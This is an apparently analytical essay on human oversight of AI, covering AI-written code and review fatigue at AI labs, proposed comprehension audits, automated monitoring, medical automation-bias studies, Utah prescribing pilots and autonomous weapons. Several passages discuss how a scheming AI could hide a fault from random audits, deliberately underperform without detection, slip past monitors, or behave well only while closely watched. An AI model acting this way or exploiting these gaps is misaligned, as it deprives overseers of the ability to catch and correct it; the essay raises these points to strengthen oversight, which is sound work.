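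Someone who only has to accept or reject a theorem doesn't need to understand its proof, but understanding matters more when people decide what to do with the theorem. Suppose an AI proves that a certain training method always produces an honest model, under a list of assumptions. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows, but a person still has to judge whether the assumptions hold for real models and whether the theorem defines "honest" correctly.

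### Work without a readable specification

Lean can also verify software, hardware and communication protocols, according to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This works well when a short specification covers everything that matters. A sorting program, for example, must put its output in order and keep exactly the items it was given. A specification with only the first condition would accept a program that always returned an empty list, and a reader can spot that omission without knowing how the program works. Most ordinary software has no complete specification, so its reviewers have to read the code or rely on tests.

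When a system acts on the physical world, a proof covers only a mathematical description of it. An AI could prove that braking software always stops a car within a certain distance, given equations for the tyres and the road. An engineer would still have to check whether those equations hold on ice.

Research plans are harder to check by machine than proofs. A computer can check that a plan's budget adds up and that its experiments have enough participants for the intended statistics. But the most important question is whether the experiments would settle what the researchers want to know, and nobody can write that down as a precise condition. If the plan is meant to test whether a model is scheming, reviewers have to think of other explanations for each possible result, including some that the plan's author may have missed or concealed.

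With policy advice, people also disagree about what they want. Suppose an AI recommends a new tax because it would reduce poverty. Lean could verify that the tax would reduce poverty under a set of economic assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true or that the reduction would be worth the cost. A long formal proof could make the advice seem more certain than it is by drawing attention away from those assumptions.

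A model's values may be the hardest case. "This model never deceives its users" is about as short as the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians have precisely defined every term in the hypothesis, while nobody has defined deception in terms of the billions of numbers that make up a model. A simple substitute, such as requiring that every sentence the model writes be true, would still let it mislead people by leaving things out. An AI might be able to write a better definition, but if it took thousands of lines, people would have to understand it before they could learn from a proof whether the model was honest.

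## AI-written code and research inside AI companies

When software has not been formally verified, engineers usually catch faults by reading one another's changes before adding them to a shared codebase. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build AI, which strains this practice. Some of that code trains, tests or monitors the next generation of AI systems, so a missed fault could affect systems that people will later rely on.

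### What AI does and what people still do

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar figures from executives at OpenAI (80% of code) and Google (75% of new code).

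Claude also does research. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

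Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track the automation of AI research and development. By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of this work at the company, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude study how people and AI carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated each kind of task was, so the estimate itself relies on AI.

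OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. They also set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

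In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. By late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

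None of these figures measures how well people understood the work they approved. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve Claude-led work without understanding it.

Outsiders can't easily check what the companies report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

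### Too much to read or too hard to understand

Anthropic expects that once AI's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review what AI writes. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". The company says code review has already become a bottleneck.

A reviewer may fail because there is too much work to read or because the work is too hard to understand. A company could find out which by planting a fault in a single change and giving a skilled reviewer unlimited time to examine it. The problem is volume if the reviewer finds a fault that reviewers usually miss in their daily work, and difficulty if the reviewer still misses it.

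Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. The evidence on code supports them. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, judged partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. But there is far more of it. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need the whole working day to read eight times as much code with the same care.

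Volume is also the easier problem to fix, at least in principle. A company could hire more reviewers, review only the riskiest changes or slow the flow of new code. *The Final Bottleneck*, a software developer's blog post, describes a project called Pi that automatically closes proposed changes from people it doesn't trust. An AI company could similarly cap how much code its agents submit, but it would then fall behind competitors without a cap.

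AI models themselves are already so difficult to understand that this limits human oversight of them. An engineer can read every line of the code that trains a model and still be unable to explain why the model sometimes cheats on its tasks. This was true before AI wrote any of the code. A company that fully understood its code could therefore still approve a model with a serious fault.

Too much output can also make the work harder to understand. Someone who hasn't read the last six months of changes to a system may not understand today's change, even with plenty of time to study it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that his colleagues were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research". He barely looked at raw code himself. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea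 what I've been up to anymore".

### Reviewers under pressure

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects, whose reviews are public. They compared the first three months of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Their data covered 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter.

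By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line of code had fallen to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. A second person still reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For the 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the share with a human review fell from about 50% in 2024 to a low of under 30%.

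Reviewers may be working as hard as before. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in 2024, or nearly three times as much. If each line receives 36% to 46% as many comments as before, each contributor's code still receives about 1.0 to 1.3 times as many in total. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall rate, but it is consistent with reviewers spreading the same attention over more code.

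Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Reviewers might write fewer because AI tools have already fixed the minor problems, and they can read code carefully without commenting. The figures also come from public projects, and companies may review their private code differently.

People who work with AI agents have to approve actions as well as finished code. An agent may ask for permission each time before it runs a command or changes a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, discusses approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to them. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is harmful, someone who approves them all without checking is right 99.5% of the time and may not learn about the mistake until much later.

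The three researchers also describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. They warn of a feedback loop in which AI developers may use people's reactions to train later agents. If tired users approve bad actions, training could reward those actions. Their position paper draws on user reports and research into older kinds of automation, so it gives no estimate of how many harmful actions tired users let through.

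AI may also make it harder to learn the skills that reviewers need. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging than those who didn't, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The experiments concerned people learning something new, so they don't show that experts lose existing skills.

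Still, today's senior engineers mostly learned to program without AI agents, and their replacements may have written and debugged much less code themselves. They may also learn less from colleagues. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at sessions where staff helped researchers fix their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. The oversight threshold could therefore fall even if AI systems stopped improving.

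### A minimum level of understanding

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lower limit on human understanding, called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. As AI takes over more work, people understand less of it, and below this threshold their oversight is no longer meaningful. Lin and colleagues would periodically test people without AI help to check whether they are still above the threshold. Institutions would take measures to keep people from falling below it and would step in when they did.

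The oversight threshold is a level of AI capability and the Cognitive Integrity Threshold is a level of human understanding, but the two probably depend on each other. A team that knows its training software well might catch sabotage by an agent capable enough to deceive a team that reads only the agent's summaries.

It is hard to determine how well a team must understand its own systems to oversee them. Researchers could test several teams' understanding, plant faults in their systems and compare each team's score with the share of faults it catches. If teams below a certain score catch almost nothing, that score is a natural minimum. If the catch rate falls gradually as scores fall, someone has to choose a pass mark according to how much harm a missed fault could do. The required level may also depend on the tools available, because people may need less understanding to confirm a fault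 that an AI critic has found than to find it themselves.

Bodkin and colleagues note that the proposal doesn't specify how to apply the limit at a leading AI company and doesn't require work to stop when people fall below it. Their comprehension audits are meant to fill this gap.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Auditors would choose a piece of work that changed the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. The work might include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be accountable for all of it, however much AI had done. The auditors would study the code, the results and the records of decisions before telling the team about the audit. They would then schedule a meeting at short notice to limit the team's time to prepare.

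Suppose AI agents have rewritten the software that removes exam questions from a model's training data to keep the model from memorising the answers. Auditors might ask how the software handles a translated question, why it allows a certain degree of similarity to exam questions, and how it differs from what the team requested. Staff would have to answer without help from AI, and at least one person in the room would have to be able to answer each important question.

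The audit would demand three levels of understanding, depending on the subject.

| Level | Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Thorough answers from at least one person on every important question |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge of the findings and proper care in analysing them |
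| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The last level is necessary because nobody could pass without it. Regulators already test whether nuclear plant operators understand their plants, but engineers know far more about how a reactor works than about how a large AI model works. An audit could therefore establish that people understand how they built a model, but not that they understand the model itself.

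The result would be a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap in the team's knowledge would mean a failure. The company would then have to pause the release of every system that depended on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team showed that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. A team could appeal, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal. If a team didn't hold the meeting in time, the same restrictions would apply until it did.

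### Cost and cheating

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access to the company's systems. Even at $300 an hour, the auditors would cost about $300,000. By OpenAI's figures, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, so 25 such researchers would use more than $300,000 of AI in 20 working days. The more serious problems are delays after a failed audit and the need for auditors who know as much as the people they question. Few organisations have such auditors, and many of those organisations depend on AI companies for access.

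Twenty-two audits are enough to detect a widespread problem. If a share *r* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*.

If the failure rate is 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. But if all 22 teams passed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 13%. Random audits are also unlikely to reach any particular dangerous change. If a company produced 1,000 major pieces of work in three months, each would have about a 2% chance of being audited. A scheming system that hid one fault would probably avoid detection unless the auditors had another reason to check that piece of work.

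Staff might cheat by studying the work after learning of the audit. The short notice makes this harder, and the auditors can ask unexpected follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers. The auditors are also supposed to judge what the team understood when it approved the work, so staff would have to disclose anything they had learned since. Bodkin and colleagues want failures to have no effect on performance reviews, which would give staff less reason to cheat. But the company would still have a strong reason to want a pass, because a failure could delay a major release. Bodkin and colleagues therefore prefer outside auditors whom the company doesn't choose.

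A team that asked AI for a thorough explanation of every change before approving it would be harder to deal with. The practice is legitimate, and people can learn a lot from a good explanation. But if the explanation left out a fault, the team might answer questions about the change fluently and sincerely without ever mentioning the fault.

### Explaining a system and finding its faults

A team can answer all of the auditors' questions correctly and still miss a fault. The engineers in the earlier example might understand exactly how their software compares training data with exam questions, yet not notice if the agents had added a line that skipped files from one source. The auditors would discover the problem only if they asked about that source or found the line themselves. CriticGPT found a similar bug in a check on folder names. A programmer could have explained the purpose of the check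 without noticing that it failed.

There is some reason to think that understanding a change helps reviewers catch its faults. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers named understanding a change as their main difficulty, and in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve even reviews that are never audited.

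No one has tried the audits at an AI company, and the proposed pilot wouldn't show whether teams that pass catch more faults than teams that fail. It would measure how often auditors find gaps in a team's knowledge, whether they agree with one another and whether they finish their preparation on time. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a separate proposal in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and observes whether its oversight catches the attempt. Combining this with the audits would be a much better test. If teams that passed their audits caught no more of the sabotage than other teams, the audits would not be measuring the ability to oversee.

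Even then, a failed audit could be a useful warning. A team that can't say what its system is supposed to do will struggle to notice when the system does something else. Failing an audit is therefore stronger evidence of weak oversight than passing one is of good oversight.

### Managing by exception

AI companies are trying a different solution, in which AI reads the code and people deal with problems as they come up. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that review became the new constraint after AI sped up writing code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by having a team of Claude instances review the code. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* describes a version for customers, meant to find bugs human reviewers might miss.

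Bodkin and colleagues summarise Cherny's July 2026 guide to how organisations adopt AI. At the guide's third step, agents do the work under automatic review and people manage only the exceptions. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Neither step requires anyone to show that they understand the work. Cherny placed Anthropic at the third step, "pushing toward 4".

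Scale is a good practical reason for this approach. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. At ten seconds per decision, checking that month's decisions would take about 1,400 people a full year. Even a large review staff would have to let software choose most of what they looked at.

Automated review also catches faults that people miss. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. This is a good reason to add AI review, but weak evidence that it can replace human reading, because the sample contained only bugs that had already got past Anthropic's engineers. To justify removing human reviewers, the company would also need to know how often the AI would miss bugs that people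 catch.

Managing by exception works only if the automated system recognises the exceptions. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of the highest priority go to people. AI therefore determines both which transcripts are suspicious and which of those a person sees. If a monitor classifies a harmful action as normal, no person reviews it. The fact-checking method of Jain and colleagues had the same weakness, because people never saw the errors the AI was confident about.

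A model that deliberately did poor work would be especially hard to catch, because poor effort may leave no bad code to find. An unfinished experiment looks much the same whether the problem was too hard or the model stopped trying. A company could reduce this risk by having people read some work that the monitors had not flagged. If 1% of transcripts showed a model holding back, a random sample of 50 a week would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and the chance would rise above 99% over three months. But the readers would need to know the research well enough to tell whether the model had tried.

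## Doctors working with medical AI

AI companies publish little about how often their engineers miss an AI's mistakes, but medical researchers have measured this for doctors. Doctors have years of training and the authority to overrule the software, and patients can sue them if they make a mistake. They can also usually do the task without AI, so when they accept a wrong diagnosis, the task was often within their ability.

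Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The European Union's AI Act now names this bias as a risk. The review discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

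| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

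Doctors can also ignore good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI correctly identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of them. Seeing the AI's advice changed the cardiologists' reports little, and the most experienced were especially unlikely to change theirs. Long experience may make doctors harder to sway in general, which protects patients from a bad system but also limits how much they benefit from a good one.

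### The practice that supervisors lose

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. Automation leaves the operator with two tasks, watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. The operator also needs them when the job is hardest, because a fault usually calls for unusual actions. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

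Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand and relied on those skills, which their successors would never acquire. Radiologists who learned to read scans before AI arrived are in a similar position.

Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in, much as tired software reviewers can approve an agent's requests without reading them.

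Bainbridge's most serious objection is that even an attentive and skilled supervisor has "an impossible task" when checking a decision that a company gave to a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. This fairly describes the position of a doctor who must accept or reject a diagnosis immediately, with no further test to check it. It is too strong as a general rule, because a patient's recovery can show that a treatment was right even if no doctor would have chosen it.

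Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could also have the computer make decisions using methods and speeds that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The best automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get little practice at stepping in.

### An AI that gets worse

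*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI fails. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but only 11 were experienced doctors. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 18 were final-year medical students.

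Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that they were told was 96% accurate. The researchers had in fact set the AI's answers, making them correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

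Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% on the first ten recordings to 58.3% on the last ten. Accepting every AI diagnosis would have scored 90% on the first ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so participants accepted about 42% of its diagnoses there. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had.

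Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their answers. This method, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think before the AI can influence them. It didn't improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, this group was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

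The first group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate, so these participants could still judge the recordings. But they lost confidence in their own answers, and did so before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

For any one recording, that doubt was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the doctor should expect the AI to be right about 86% of the time and so defer to it.

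The number of disagreements is much more informative. This doctor would expect to disagree with the AI on about two in every ten recordings, but an AI that was always wrong would produce about eight disagreements. If the AI were 96% accurate, eight or more would occur less than once in 5,000 sets of ten recordings. A doctor thinking about one patient at a time may not keep count, but a hospital's software could. Even if cognitive forcing did not make doctors more accurate, it would supply the necessary data by recording each doctor's opinion before the AI could change it.

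Schlicker and colleagues likewise recommend that hospitals and developers monitor AI across many patients, because a doctor under time pressure is less able to see such patterns.

Other research supports forming an opinion first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. The heart-sound study had only 24 people per group, and the order made a clear difference in the unexpected direction only on the last ten recordings. It is therefore better evidence that cognitive forcing is unreliable than that it does harm.

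The experiment was also artificial. Few medical systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and participants could not examine a patient or see other test results. In practice, the fault would probably be subtler and the doctor busier, although having more information about the patient might help the doctor notice it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

AI has done much better in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them look for signs of cancer.

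| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's main goal of showing that AI wouldn't increase them by more than 20%.

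Screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, based on these rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so some of the 80 extra cancers may have been ones that the next screening would have found anyway, or that would never have caused symptoms. The benefit to patients may be smaller than the rise in detection suggests, but screening with AI produced no more false alarms and required less reading by radiologists.

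Participants in the heart-sound study learned to trust a system that then failed. In the Swedish trial, nobody secretly made the AI worse, so radiologists who learned to rely on it to a certain extent could keep doing so.

The screening programme had also divided the work between the AI and people in advance. The AI chose how many radiologists would read each mammogram, with a minimum of one. Radiologists didn't have to work out during a shift whether the whole system had broken down.

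Finally, the researchers could find out what screening had missed. An overlooked cancer often grows until a doctor diagnoses it, so they could count these interval cancers without asking radiologists to rate their own performance. But this takes years. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. Counting interval cancers can show whether a stable system works, but a hospital whose AI started to fail last month would find out far too late.

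The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it doesn't show how often radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong. They might have missed a sudden fault, as the participants in the heart-sound study did. A fault in the sorting could even reduce human scrutiny, because a mammogram wrongly sent to one radiologist would lose the second reading that standard screening provides.

### The price of disagreeing

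A doctor's personal stake in the outcome doesn't always encourage independent judgement. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that doctors who overrule an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but only 48.8% did when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

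In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's may protect doctors in court even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Doctors who know how juries react have a reason to follow an AI's warning when in doubt, whether or not they believe it.

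### Approving less as the record grows

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. Physicians check its work closely at first and less closely as it builds a track record. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and must refer severe cases, pregnant patients and anyone under 18 to a person. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits the pilot for 12 months and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output.

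*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a plan with three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a plan that is stricter in some ways. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. The AI can advance only after hundreds of cases in which physicians agreed with it at least 95% of the time and it never missed a patient it should have referred. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

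For mild acne, this may be a sensible tradeoff. The wrong cream rarely does lasting damage, patients can ask for a physician at any time, and a severe adverse event triggers a return to full review. The office says it is less willing to test AI where mistakes would do more harm or be harder to undo.

A separate pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows that progress through the stages isn't automatic. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in April. According to Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, the board wanted the state to suspend it because renewals require a fresh clinical assessment. In November, a practitioner was still authorising every request. The state had also tightened the rules, so the pilot must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance, instead of 250 across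 all drugs. This is an improvement because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another.

Utah state slides with early data from the Doctronic pilot show that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. But agreement is a poor measure of accuracy if reviewers defer to the AI. Suppose Nolla's AI gets 10% of prescriptions wrong, and a physician approves all the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The physician and the AI then agree 96% of the time, which would satisfy the 95% requirement. Adding a second, equally accurate physician helps if the two make mistakes independently. If either can object, agreement drops to 93.6% and the AI no longer meets the requirement.

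*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the heart-sound study, recommends testing reviewers with planted errors and setting thresholds at which decisions must pass from the machine to a person. Utah could run such tests safely in the first stage by intercepting the planted prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy.

Rare mistakes would still be hard to find. If one prescription in 500 is harmful, the chance that none is harmful is 82% for the first 100 prescriptions and 37% for the first 500. Under 10% sampling, a later mistake has a 90% chance of going unchecked unless someone reports a problem. Some patients won't report one, since a person whose rash isn't acne may stop using the cream and never contact the company. The pilot therefore has no equivalent of the interval cancers that revealed what Swedish screening had missed.

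In November, Utah published a draft law that sets a stricter standard for review. Nonalgorithmic explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to judge each output for the particular patient before it takes effect, with the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or reviewing with too little time or information would not count. By this definition, the later stages of the acne pilot have no meaningful review. The draft would allow such systems only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's.

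Reducing review also assumes that the system will keep behaving as it did while physicians were checking everything. A software update or a different mix of patients could make the system's early record a poor guide. Unlike acne software, a scheming AI would have a reason to behave better while it was being watched, and it could wait to misbehave until physicians were checking only a sample.

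## Human control over autonomous weapons

Utah's draft definition of meaningful review resembles a standard that campaigners first proposed for weapons. In 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, meaning that a person's part in a decision to use force must be more than formal. In later papers, it argued from the premises that almost everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't have substantive control.

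Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A group of experts from those states, the GGE on LAWS, worked for three years on a draft. The December version, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This would include a drone that attacks any tank it finds in a valley, even if a person chose the valley and the type of target, but not a drone whose operator picks out each tank.

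### What people have to understand

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), set three requirements. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. And the weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that people can control it effectively. A pilot who fires a homing missile doesn't need to know how it processes radar signals, but must know what else in the area it might home in on.

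Horowitz and Scharre also warn against holding new weapons to a standard of control that older weapons never met. Bomber crews in the Second World War chose where to release their bombs but had little control over where the bombs landed. The comparison is fair for precision but less helpful for weapons that choose their own targets. A person chose the bomber's target even when the bombs missed it, whereas an autonomous weapon can accurately hit a target it should not have chosen.

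The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more general account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. If commanders want to spare soldiers who surrender, a weapon that can't recognise surrender fails this condition, no matter how closely an operator watches it.

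The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and how it might affect the world, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible. Because this person could be an engineer instead of the operator, the condition, taken literally, leaves a gap. An engineer might know that a weapon confuses buses with army trucks in fog, while the commander who sends it out on a foggy morning does not.

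The United States uses a more flexible standard. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2018 that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. They said human judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon hadn't released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

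The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't anticipate and limit, and to restrict the others by type of target, area and duration. These restrictions reduce how much the user has to understand. If a weapon searches for enemy radars over 100 square kilometres for half an hour, its user may be able to find out what is in that area and what is likely to change in that time. If the same weapon searches 10,000 square kilometres for six hours, the user can no longer know what it will encounter.

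The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but unlike a warship, it may be back in ordinary service by the time a weapon strikes it. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a weapon might fail to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering.

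Most of these accounts ask people to understand what the weapon is likely to do in the place where they use it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls this "functional understanding" in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). The operator has to understand the attack, and the software only as far as it affects the attack. None of the accounts requires an operator to explain why a neural network classified a shape as a tank.

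This is a reasonable demand for the radar-hunting weapon because the required knowledge comes from outside the weapon. Engineers can test it against real radars, and the user can learn what is in the area from maps and scouts.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Operators of the Patriot, an American air defence system, relied heavily on the information it provided. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

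A British board of inquiry found that the first crew had seen a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew fired in self-defence. The Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and had taught them little about false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air.

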